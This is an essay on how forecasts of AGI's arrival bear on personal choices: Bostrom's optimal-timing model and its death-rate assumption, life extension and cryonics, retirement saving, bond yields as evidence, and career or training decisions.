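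Bostrom also separates the time until somebody can build AGI from any pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a ten-year delay because the technology is hard would add less safety per year than a pause after AGI is built.

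All of these results depend on how fast safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this as the central problem in deciding how fast to develop AI. In Gan's scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, a company that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the danger about every three months. This is a fall of roughly 94% a year, near the fast end of Bostrom's range. If the research is much less productive, the same protection could take years. Slowing down is also dangerous because it keeps existing AI systems in use for longer before safer ones replace them.

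### The death rate in Bostrom's model

The formula gives everyone the same yearly death rate, 1/40 or 2.5%, at every age. Economists have long used this assumption because it makes the mathematics easy. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) calls the best-known version, the "perpetual youth" model, elegant "even if not fully realistic". The assumption causes a large error when applied to questions about waiting.

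With a 2.5% risk of death each year, the model gives everyone a 22% chance of dying during a ten-year wait. In the American life table, the chance is about 2% for a 30-year-old and about 24% for a 70-year-old. The model therefore gives a 30-year-old nearly the risk that a 70-year-old actually faces. Most deaths come late in life, so an average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies each year.

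Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day shows how large the error is. It comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's eight billion people, while a 2.5% rate would mean 200 million. If the formula uses 0.8%, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait for the world's population rises from eight months to about 11 years. In practice it would be a little shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick should prefer earlier dates than the young, but he uses the constant rate to calculate the delays.

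For a single person, the comparison is simple if life after AGI would be so long that the years before it hardly matter. The person then wants the best chance of being alive after AGI arrives. Waiting ten years improves that chance if

(1 − q) × (1 − later risk) > 1 − risk now,

where q is the chance of dying during the wait. For a 30-year-old, with the life table's 1.6% rounded up to 2%, a fall in AI risk from 20% to anything below about 18.4% makes the wait worthwhile. A 70-year-old can't gain from it at all. Even if AI became perfectly safe, they would have a 76% chance of living to benefit, compared with 80% if AGI arrived now.

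| Age | Chance of dying in ten years | If risk starts at 20%, it must fall below | If risk starts at 50%, it must fall below | Best wait from 20%, with risk falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 18.4% | 49% | About 18 years |
| 50 | 5.5% | 15.3% | 47% | About 10 years |
| 70 | 24% | Can't gain | 34% | About 2 years |
| Any age, in Bostrom's model | 22% | Can't gain | 36% | 8 months |

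The last column uses Bostrom's 1,400 years and his rule for when to launch, but with rough yearly death rates that rise with age. Waiting 18 years would raise the 30-year-old's chance of being alive after AGI from 80% to about 93%. For the 70-year-old, the best wait is two years, which adds only about half a percentage point. An older person therefore loses little if AGI arrives immediately, but a great deal if it takes ten years.

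These figures assume that AI becomes safer every year throughout the wait. If safety research stalled after five years, the 30-year-old would gain nothing from the other 13 years of the 18-year wait. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of years. People under about 50 probably gain from a later AGI unless the danger hardly falls, and people over 70 gain only if the danger is high or falls very fast.

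### Whether the treatments would arrive

In the simulation, solving aging takes an average of five years. One commenter called this "extremely wild", because attempts to slow aging have achieved very little and experiments on aging require people to age. More intelligence may not speed up a trial that has to follow its subjects for 20 years. Bostrom similarly argues that medical discoveries made by AI just short of AGI would still have to go through long clinical trials and then reach the whole world.

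Slow trials matter most to old people. If treatments arrived ten years after AGI, about a quarter of people who were 70 when AGI arrived would die before getting them, but only about 2% of those who were 30. However, one reader of the LessWrong copy of *AKA My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* pointed out that treatments only need to keep people alive until better ones arrive, not stop aging entirely. That helps a 30-year-old, who can wait for several rounds of improvement, more than someone who needs the first round to work.

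Other readers questioned the 80% chance that aging is ever solved, which the author had chosen "without much thinking". One put the chance of just one obstacle, that the people who decide an AGI's values might oppose very long lives, above 20%. Another suggested that regulators might keep AGI inside laboratories for 20 or 30 years for safety. Treatments would then come late even if AGI came early, and a person could live with the danger for decades before getting the benefits.

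Even if treatments exist, some people might not be able to get them. If AI does all paid work better and more cheaply than people, most people will need some other income and enough political power to keep it. The author replied that the simulation already counts running out of the resources needed to survive as death from AGI. But it has no category for people who have enough to live on and still can't afford a treatment for aging.

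None of this changes the result of Bostrom's simplest comparison, in which launching gives a longer average lifespan than never launching. Suppose the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and survivors have some chance y of living 1,400 years and otherwise live the usual 40. Launching then raises the average whenever y is above about 0.7%. This would still be true if the simulation's 80% figure for y were a hundred times too high.

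This is a good reason not to rely on the average alone. If y is 1%, 99% of the survivors have taken a 20% risk of death and gained no extra years. Most people would reasonably refuse that bet, even if it raises the average. Risk aversion and discounting, which Bostrom includes in his later models, both give less weight to a small chance of an extremely long life.

### What the calculation leaves out

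Bostrom explicitly counts only people alive today. But an AI catastrophe could prevent all future generations from existing, while a ten-year delay would harm them very little. Someone who gives future people even a small fraction of the weight of living ones might therefore prefer a much longer wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

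In a published reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects strongly to this omission. He accepts that AI which does what people want could greatly extend life, but calls the push for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He also doubts that the model reflects what people alive today want. He thinks that if you asked a typical person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would reject the idea rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

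Jan Kulveit made a similar criticism in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objecting that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later date, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He said he doesn't endorse the focus on existing people as a complete view, but thinks it is worth working out as part of a more complicated one.

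Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka answered, and this seems right, that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

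Averages also don't show who lives and who dies. Bostrom lets the risk x stand for the expected share of people the launch kills. The simplest model would then accept a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity if the remaining 3% lived 1,400 years each, since the average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years per person. Few people would call that an improvement. Some outcomes may be worse than death, and a longer life would make them worse. One commenter feared that whoever controls the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

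Another objection, from a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, was that Bostrom treats extending life without superintelligence as a side case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He does calculate that the best pauses get longer if ordinary death rates fall sharply. In one of his examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far.

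### A choice for society, a forecast for one person

Governments and companies can try to change when AGI arrives, and Bostrom's model is about that choice. He warns that the model alone doesn't support any policy, because a real pause could go wrong. For example, development might move to less careful companies or countries, or chips might pile up during the pause and cause a dangerous jump in AI capabilities afterwards. A society would also have to weigh the interests of its 30-year-olds against those of its 70-year-olds, and calculating average lifespans can't settle how to do that.

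One person can't choose when AGI arrives, only forecast it. If they raise their estimate of the chance that it is more than ten years away, what that implies for their lifespan depends on the reason. If developers have agreed to wait until AI is safer, a 30-year-old should expect to live longer. If AGI is late because the technology is hard, safety researchers get more time but may not know what kind of system to prepare for. If a large war has stopped the research, the war may be the greater danger.

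ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI argues that even most selfish people shouldn't try to speed AGI up. Doing so would make them less likely to die before AGI but more likely to die from it, and working on AI safety or living healthily would serve them better. It argues that speeding AGI up makes sense only for people who value their own life more than everything else combined and who would probably die before AGI otherwise.

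### Health habits and brain preservation

The possibility of a very long life makes staying alive until AGI more valuable. The simulation's author guesses that healthy living and avoiding dangerous activities could raise the chance of living until AGI by about one percentage point. That looks reasonable for a young person over several decades but too high over ten years, because a 30-year-old has only a 1.6% chance of dying in that time. If better habits cut ordinary death rates by a fifth, a 30-year-old's chance of surviving the decade would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, and a 70-year-old's by almost five.

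For young people, health habits matter more if AGI arrives late. Someone who is 30 will probably be alive in 2036 whatever they eat, but if AGI takes until 2060, they must first live through their fifties and early sixties, when smoking and untreated high blood pressure kill far more people than at younger ages. Good habits also help if AGI never arrives, so nobody needs to predict when it will arrive before adopting them.

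Extreme caution is harder to justify. The author considers a one-in-a-million chance of death, roughly the risk of a day's skiing. For someone with 40 years left, that risk shortens expected life by 21 minutes. The loss would be about 12 hours for someone certain of 1,400 years, and about five hours at the simulation's 43% chance of seeing aging solved. The author, imagining a life of a million years, puts the loss at a year and would not ski. One commenter thought even a million years was far too low. By that reasoning a person should hardly leave the house, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on a guess about a lifespan nobody has ever reached.

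The only option left for people who die before AGI is to have their brains preserved in the hope that later technology can revive them. The usual method is cryonics, which keeps the body or brain at a very low temperature. The forum thread *Best shot at immortality?* includes the advice that people under 30 should concentrate on staying alive and that cryonics is probably the best chance for people over 60.

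Whether that is right for older people depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that preservation has a 5% chance of leading to revival. Over the next ten years it would add about 1.2 percentage points to a 70-year-old's chance of being alive after AGI (24% × 5%), much less than the almost five points from better health. If AGI were 30 years away, a 70-year-old would almost certainly die first however healthily they lived, and preservation would provide nearly all of their chance of being alive after AGI.

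Preservation still fails if AGI kills everyone, or if nobody revives the people who were preserved. But a commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that his argument for accepting a high risk of failure works at least as well for cryonics, which doesn't endanger anyone else. Bostrom replied that current methods have a "somewhat decent chance" of preserving people well enough, and that this may have been true for decades, yet hardly anyone signs up. He thinks one reason is that people don't want to wake up cut off from the society they knew.

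## Saving and retirement

People who save for retirement expect to be alive to spend the money, and to need it. AGI could make either expectation wrong. For someone who plans to stop work at the end of 2036, the chance that AGI is more than ten years away is the chance of retiring before it arrives. That chance is about 85% on the expert panel's figures, so a reader who trusts the panel has little reason to change a plan that is nearly complete. It is 24% on Kokotajlo's figures, which gives a reader who trusts them much more reason to reconsider.

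A 28-year-old who plans to retire at 67 will do so in 2065, so the ten-year figure leaves out most of her remaining working years. The panel's median answers imply a 60% chance (0.8 × 0.75) that AGI arrives before she retires.

### Four outcomes for a young saver

Knowing the chance of AGI before retirement isn't enough to decide how much to save, because AGI could make savings worthless or more valuable than ever. In the table, the 40% comes from the panel. The other chances are invented, on the assumption that AGI has a 10% chance of killing her and a one-in-three chance of leaving her dependent on what she owns.

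| Outcome by 2065 | Chance | Effect on saving today |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI before retirement | 40% | Save as usual |
| AGI kills her | 6% | Save less |
| Abundance, in which savings hardly matter | 34% | Save less |
| Wages fall and capital is worth more | 20% | Save more |

Elon Musk expects abundance and predicts that retirement savings "won't matter", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. But an economy can produce plenty without everyone getting a share. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, hopes governments would distribute some of the gains. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he says he has no clear picture of how they would do it, and that surprisingly few people are working on the question.

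Economists don't agree on what would happen to wages either. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Korinek and Suh in which wages may rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI. The possibility of a collapse is the strongest reason to save more. Suppose the 28-year-old has 60 years to live and wants to spend the same amount each year. If she works for 40 of those years, she has to save a third of her wages. If wages stop after ten years, she has to save 83%. Returns on her savings or help from the state would lower both figures.

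Owning more might also bring an advantage that wages can't, a larger share of the labour done by AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's share of that labour depends on its wealth when the AI is invented. Households compete to build wealth before then, and in the baseline scenarios one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, against about 3% without the competition. The result assumes that wealth decides who controls the AI, which a government could change by taxing or sharing the proceeds.

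Some people who expect AGI soon plan to put their savings into AI companies' shares as insurance against losing their jobs. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which investors pay extra for AI shares for this reason. According to the paper's preface, AI agents wrote everything except the preface. If investors already pay extra, a new buyer still gets the insurance, but not at a bargain price. The shares could also fall sharply if AGI is late, and someone who works in the AI industry might lose their job at the same time.

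### How much less to save

A small model turns these outcomes into a saving rate. A person earns 1 unit of income now and nothing later. They save a share s, spend the rest, and live later on the savings and their return r. P is the chance that money matters to them later, which in the table is 40% + 20%, or 60%. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing, they choose s to maximise

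ln(1 − s) + P × ln(s(1 + r)).

At the best choice, moving a little money from now to later neither helps nor hurts, so 1/(1 − s) = P/s. Solving this gives

s = P / (1 + P).

The return r does not affect how much the person saves, because with logarithmic utility a higher return makes saving more rewarding and less necessary by equal amounts. The person saves 50% when P is 1 and 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, when P is 0.6. A 40% fall in the chance that money matters therefore reduces saving by only 25%.

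A rule of thumb suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a larger cut. It is to save a fraction of the normal amount equal to the estimated chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. If someone uses P as that fraction, saving at P = 0.6 falls from 50% to 30%, leaving 70 units to spend now and 30 later. One more unit is then worth 1/70 now and 0.6/30, or 1/50, later, so they would do better to save more. Saving less leaves them poorer in old age if money still matters then, which makes each extra unit saved more valuable.

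However, few people save half their income. Retirement is usually shorter than a working life, and savings earn interest over decades. Giving later life a weight w in the formula changes the share saved to wP/(1 + wP). When P = 1, a w of about 0.18 gives a normal saving rate of 15%.

| Chance that later money matters, P | Cut if the normal rate is 50% | Cut if the normal rate is 15% | Proportional cut |
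|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 60% | 25% | 36% | 40% |
| 30% | 54% | 66% | 70% |
| 10% | 82% | 88% | 90% |

For someone who would normally save 15%, the proportional cut is nearly right. Most of the rule's error comes from counting only the chance of no AGI. For the 28-year-old, that chance is 40%, so the rule cuts her saving by 60%. Adding the 20% chance that AGI arrives and she needs capital reduces the cut to 36%. The rule's author mentions such cases and thinks people may want to save somewhat more than the rule suggests, but makes an exception for anyone who expects to lose their job to automation soon.

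An early forecast doesn't reduce saving to zero either. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of no AGI by 2065 is below 10%. If it is 8%, and people still depend on capital in a third of the scenarios where AGI arrives, P is about 39%. Saving in the two-period model then falls by 44%. In this case, the chance that money still matters after AGI affects the result far more than the date AGI arrives.

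The model leaves out several things, and most of them favour saving more:

- It treats wages as safe until retirement. A person who may lose their income at 40 needs savings at 40.
- It ignores strong fears of poverty. With a relative risk aversion of two (logarithmic utility has one) and no interest, the cut at P = 0.6 falls from 25% to 13%.
- If medicine greatly extends life without making everyone rich, the money has to last much longer.
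- Children or other heirs may need the money even if the saver dies.

A state pension reduces what people need from their own savings. Any chance that the state would support people whose wages disappear is also a reason to save less.

A saver who stops can start again later, but she can't recover the years she skipped. Suppose the 28-year-old stops saving until the end of 2036 and AGI hasn't arrived by then. At a return of 4% above inflation, the first ten years of steady contributions would have supplied 41% of her fund at 67. To catch up, she would have to save about 26% of her income from then on instead of 15%. By contrast, if she keeps saving and AGI makes everyone rich, she will have given up some holidays and restaurant meals in her thirties.

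The money is also useful long before 67. In the forum discussion *Rational retirement plans*, someone argued against saving because superintelligence would probably arrive within 20 years. One commenter replied "What if it doesn't?" and added that people invest in nearly the same way for ten years as for 40, and are really saving for the foreseeable future. The one real difference is that holding only shares is riskier for a person who expects to need the money by 2036, because, according to the commenter, the stock market has fallen over some ten-year periods but never over a 20-year period.

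### Accounts, early withdrawal and long debts

People who expect AGI soon often object less to saving than to locking the money away. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman argues that this worry is mostly a mistake for Americans. He compares an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k), an employer-offered account in which people save from taxed income and pay no tax on the growth. Withdrawals before age 59½ can carry penalties, but Kaufman says savers can move the money to a similar personal account (a Roth IRA) and take out their own contributions without tax or penalty. Five years after opening the account, they also have some ways to take out the gains, such as a series of equal periodic payments or exemptions for hardship. Some of these options depend on the employer's consent or on leaving the job.

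An employer's match can more than make up for the penalty on early withdrawals. Suppose a worker puts $100 of untaxed pay into a traditional 401(k), where savers pay income tax on withdrawal, and her employer adds $50 that she can keep if she leaves. If she withdraws the $150 early and pays 22% income tax and a 10% penalty, she has $102 left. She would have $78 if she had taken the $100 as wages. Without the match, early withdrawal would leave her $68, so a Roth or an ordinary account is better for unmatched money that she may want soon.

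Retirement accounts also offer legal protections that would help someone who lost their job to AI. Kaufman reports that American law protects roughly the first $1.5 million in bankruptcy, and that officials generally don't count these accounts when deciding who qualifies for means-tested aid. He expects future rules to treat them the same way, so a government that supported displaced workers might count their ordinary savings against them but not their retirement accounts. He was writing in February 2024 and only about the United States. The case for keeping some savings outside a retirement account is stronger in countries that forbid early withdrawals altogether.

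Long debts can also limit a person's options. A 30-year mortgage would be a small burden if AGI brings abundance, and would not matter if it kills everyone. But if wages collapse, the borrower still owes the payments, and may have to sell the house when many others are selling theirs. A fixed rate, unlike a variable one, protects the borrower if AI-driven growth pushes interest rates up. The safest mortgage is probably a fixed-rate loan small enough that savings could cover a year or two of payments. Buying solar panels or paying a large deposit also ties up money for years, so the returns have to justify not having that money for other uses. The same is true of fees for a long degree, and the skills it teaches may also lose their value.

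### What people who expect a catastrophe do

A few people have stopped saving. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives AI a more than 50% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* describes an October 2026 interview in which he says that he still has a 401(k) from his time at Google but hasn't contributed "for a decade". The catastrophe hasn't happened in that time. In the model, a 50% chance of dying first would lead someone who normally saves 15% to cut their saving by 46%. Stopping completely makes sense only if he thinks P is close to zero or if he already has enough money.

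Mint also cites Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at around 10%. That risk alone would justify lowering a 15% saving rate only to 13.7%.

Other people keep their savings accessible. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, then in his late twenties, said he wasn't paying into his 401(k). He thought the long-run chance of a catastrophe was substantial and wanted money he could use in an AI-enabled war or some other disaster. That is a reason to have an emergency fund, but it doesn't obviously justify turning down an employer's match on other savings.

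Forum discussions contain many accounts of both kinds. One person sought counselling after their expected date for AGI moved about 20 years closer within a few months. They still saved for retirement, but spent more freely and threw more parties. A researcher in London said in 2022 that nobody at his workplace paid in more than the minimum pension contribution. An Australian wrote in February 2024 that a single week of AI news had made them regret every dollar in their pension. Kaufman kept saving while he expected serious changes within two to five years. He reasoned that his choices would make little difference if everyone ended up rich or dead, and would matter most if AI turned out to be about as important as the internet.

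These stories come from volunteers, and people who carry on saving have less reason to post. Better evidence comes from research on how people save when they expect to die early. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) asked nearly 5,000 Americans aged 28 to 78 how likely they were to survive for various periods, and compared the answers with official death rates. Young people were too pessimistic. Men aged 28 put their chance of living another five years at 92.8%, when it was 99.4%. Men aged 68 were too optimistic, putting their chance of reaching 78 at 82.4% when it was 71.4%.

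Young respondents gave too much weight to rare and vivid causes of death, such as plane crashes. Heimer and colleagues gave half of the respondents the official figures, but this made little difference to their answers. People whose beliefs were further from the official figures were more likely to save nothing or rely on credit cards, even after the researchers allowed for income and education. In a model of lifetime saving, young people with these beliefs saved 26% less than they would with accurate ones. An earlier version of the paper put the shortfall at 10%, so the estimate depends a lot on the details of the model.

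The 28-year-old's error is 6.6 percentage points over five years, as large as many estimates of the danger from AGI over ten years. A young person who estimates their chance of survival by gut feeling and then lowers it for AI may count vivid dangers twice, so it is safer to start from the life table.

Research on nuclear war is more relevant to AGI, because a nuclear war could kill savers and destroy the economy at the same time. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), the economist Joel Slemrod compared 19 rich countries in 1981–84. Where 10% more of the population thought a world war was likely, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used American telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear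 war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for many economic and psychological differences.

It is believable that fear of nuclear war reduces saving, but the estimated effect between countries is too large to be believable. If "10%" means ten percentage points, and only the newly fearful people changed their behaviour, each of them would have had to reduce saving by about 41% of income, and few people save that much. Some other difference between countries probably explains most of the gap. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), Slemrod found a large effect in American data but did not regard his tests as conclusive.

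### What interest rates imply

If enough people saved less because they expected AGI, interest rates would rise, since borrowers would have to offer more to attract the remaining savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using this to work out what investors believe. In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + risk aversion × growth rate.

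The real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is 3% if impatience is 1%, risk aversion is one and growth is 2%. It would be 31% if everyone were certain of 30% growth, which is how Chow and colleagues define the good outcome of transformative AI. The prospect of extinction also raises the rate, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth is associated with higher long-term real rates.

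Their earlier post, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or financial markets were badly wrong. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which says that prices already reflect what people know.) By 31 March 2026 the American 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms, and that the rise probably came from monetary policy. He thinks that rate rules out a confident expectation of explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and maybe 20. He also says that 5% growth, though astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

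How much the 2.75% rules out depends on the same P, the chance that money will still matter later. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on bonds, because a payment is worthless to someone who is dead or already has everything. If investors think money will still matter in 30 years with probability P, the gross yearly return they require is multiplied by P^(−1/30). That adds about 1.7 percentage points if P is 0.6 and about 5.5 if P is 0.2.

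Without AI, the 30-year rate would then have been about 1% in the first case, which is quite plausible, and an implausible minus 2.75% or so in the second. So current rates could be consistent with a 40% chance that money stops mattering within 30 years. They are also consistent with AGI arriving soon, if investors expect to need money afterwards. Interest rates are therefore weak evidence about how likely AGI is to be more than ten years away, and somewhat better evidence against the belief that savings will almost certainly be useless.

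Rates also haven't moved in the direction the theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. Dropping any one, two or three releases didn't remove the pattern.

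Under the simple theory, an average release either made investors expect growth to be 0.049 percentage points a year lower or cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If all 30 cuts had been permanent, that estimate would have fallen by almost three points in total, which seems far too much. It would also be strange for good news about AI progress to make both doom and bliss seem less likely, so the simple theory is probably missing something.

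One possible explanation is inequality. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a later model by Maresca in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI could shift wealth to people who own risky assets, while people who hold safe bonds expect to have less and so want to save more. They list other possible explanations, including heavy saving by the newly rich and a safer American government budget, but can't tell from their data which is right. If Maresca's account is right, we can't conclude from a low interest rate that investors think AGI is far away. Many of them might instead fear the fourth outcome in the table, in which wages fall and only capital pays.

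People who think the market is wrong could in principle profit by borrowing at today's rates and spending the money before AGI arrives. Commenters on *AGI and the EMH* argued over whether this works. One critic doubted that people who expect doom behave this way, and compared them to losing card players who play as if the one draw that could save them will come. An ordinary household also can't borrow for 30 years at the government's rate without offering a house as security, and it has to pay everything back if AGI is late. So even if many people came to expect AGI soon, their beliefs might have little effect on the bond market.

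## Careers, study and children

Someone who trains as a doctor gives up years of income now in return for a better job later. AGI could arrive before the benefit does, or make it worthless soon afterwards. Three properties of such a commitment determine how much AGI's date matters:

1. The time until the benefit. An evening class in Italian may pay off on next summer's holiday, but a surgeon's training pays off mostly in the 2040s and 2050s.
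2. Whether the choice can be reversed. A student can leave a course halfway through but can't get the years back.
3. Whether the benefit survives AGI. A professional salary might not, while a friendship probably would, as long as both friends do.

A simple formula combines the first and third. If S is the chance that AGI has not arrived when the benefit is due, and k is the share of the benefit that would remain after AGI, averaged over good and bad outcomes, then the commitment keeps

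S + (1 − S) × k

of its normal value. Reversibility matters separately, because it limits the loss if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

### Six years of training

A person who starts six years of medical or doctoral training in January 2027 would finish in January 2033, when the next US presidential term ends. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 37% chance that transformative AI arrives after that, with 13% in the following presidential term and 24% later. That chance is probably a bit lower now, after AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which implies a chance of over 80% that the training ends first, or about 91% if the 20% is spread evenly over the years.

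If none of the training's benefit would survive AGI, the training keeps 37% of its value on one forecast and 91% on the other. If half would survive, it keeps 69% or 95%. The larger the share that would survive, k, the less it matters which forecast is right. A doctor's training could keep some of its benefit, because the law may still require a human to approve treatment, or patients may want one. But k is hard to estimate, and it could be close to zero if wages collapse.

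The training pays off over the years after she finishes it. For a rough calculation, suppose that she could earn $50,000 a year without training. With training, she would earn nothing for six years and then $100,000 a year for 30 years. Suppose also that all wages stop when AGI arrives, and that each forecast follows straight lines between its published points.

| | Kokotajlo | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
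| Chance that training ends before AGI | 37% | About 91% |
| Average years of practice before AGI, out of 30 | 4.7 | 20 |
| Average income before AGI, with training | $470,000 | $2.0 million |
| Average income before AGI, without training | $430,000 | $1.3 million |

Training is clearly better on the panel's figures, but the averages are nearly equal on Kokotajlo's, and about $40,000 in fees would remove the difference. Training also carries a large risk that the average doesn't show, because there is a 63% chance that AGI arrives during the training. In that case she never earns anything from the training and has no savings from those years to live on.

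The result depends just as much on what she would do instead of studying. If AI will take over the $50,000 job in 2029, she gives up only two years of pay by studying. If she could start a job she likes at $80,000, she would earn slightly more on average without training, even on the panel's figures (about $2.1 million against $2.0 million). The years of study may also be good in themselves. Doctoral students usually receive a stipend and can publish research long before they finish, so they get part of the benefit early.

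A doctorate is usually easier to leave than medical training. A doctoral student who leaves after two years may still have a master's degree or a useful skill, while a medical student who leaves halfway through can't practise. Someone unsure when AGI will arrive therefore has a reason to prefer training that is worth something at each stage, and to reconsider whether to continue every year or two as the forecasts change.

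### Jobs may change before AGI

A long course can look safer than it is when judged by the chance of finishing before AGI arrives. Under the definitions used in both forecasts, AGI has to match very capable people at nearly all non-physical work. But a graduate's career is at risk as soon as AI can do most of the work in her occupation, which could happen sooner.

Programming is the clearest case. The expert panel's median date for AI that can usually complete eight-hour software tasks is 2030, about 27 years before its overall median date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters expect such AI in 2028 and the general public expects it in 2037. If the experts or the superforecasters are right, someone who starts a four-year computing degree in 2027 would graduate after these systems arrive.

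Employment also seems to be falling first among early-career workers. According to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*, their employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms between 2022 and 2025, while experienced workers' employment stayed stable. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. If this continues, a long course might lead to a profession that still exists but hires few beginners.

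In the forum discussion *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a young doctor in India wrote that he expects a few years of severe unemployment before AGI and is preparing in case they drag on. He avoids specialist training that takes more than ten years, as well as radiology and surgery, which he thinks machines will learn sooner than psychiatry. He hopes regulators will be slow to allow autonomous surgical robots. He also wants to become a citizen of a richer country that could afford to support people without work.

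His plan is sensible if he is right about the order in which jobs will disappear, but predictions of that kind have a poor record. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, pointed out that all the earlier predictions looked wrong by then, and advised people not to abandon their jobs yet. He also suggested learning to code. That suggestion looks much weaker three years later, now that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic. A skill that transfers between occupations is probably a safer choice than the job that seems hardest to automate this year.

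### Slow projects

Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that people who want AI to go well give up too easily on work that takes five years or more. His examples include writing a book, founding an organisation, starting a field of research, completing a doctorate and rising through a government department.

Toby Ord used to think there was no time to write another book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, counting the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for people to read it. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were not a concern. Small groups can also grow large over time. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

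The 80% is Ord's own figure. A five-year project that begins in January 2027 keeps about 46% of its value on Kokotajlo's distribution and about 92% on the expert panel's. On Ord's forecast, a slow project is still better than one that pays off at once if it would normally be more than 1.25 times as valuable. The threshold is 2.2 times on Kokotajlo's forecast and 1.1 times on the panel's. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. If so, many slow projects would be worth starting even on Kokotajlo's dates.

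Ord considers more than the date. AI safety gets less attention now than it probably will later, which makes immediate work more valuable, and sometimes this matters more than the chance of being too late. He guesses that an option that seems best but takes five to ten years to produce results is still the best about half the time after accounting for these considerations. He also expects the world to look very different by 2035, with different leaders and perhaps different top AI companies, so a slow project should depend as little as possible on who is in charge today.

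One commenter under the essay agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people working on AI safety should still concentrate on early dates. The commenter gave three main reasons:

- An early arrival is riskier and fewer people are preparing for it, so each person's work makes more difference. It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles today's.
- The chance of an early arrival is high enough to justify the focus. The commenter gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years.
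- Work aimed at early dates is usually still useful if AGI is late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AGI is early.

Another reader doubted the third point. AI companies have argued that AGI may come soon, so careful people should build it, and have then pushed the technology forward. Pushing it forward does harm if AGI would otherwise have come late.

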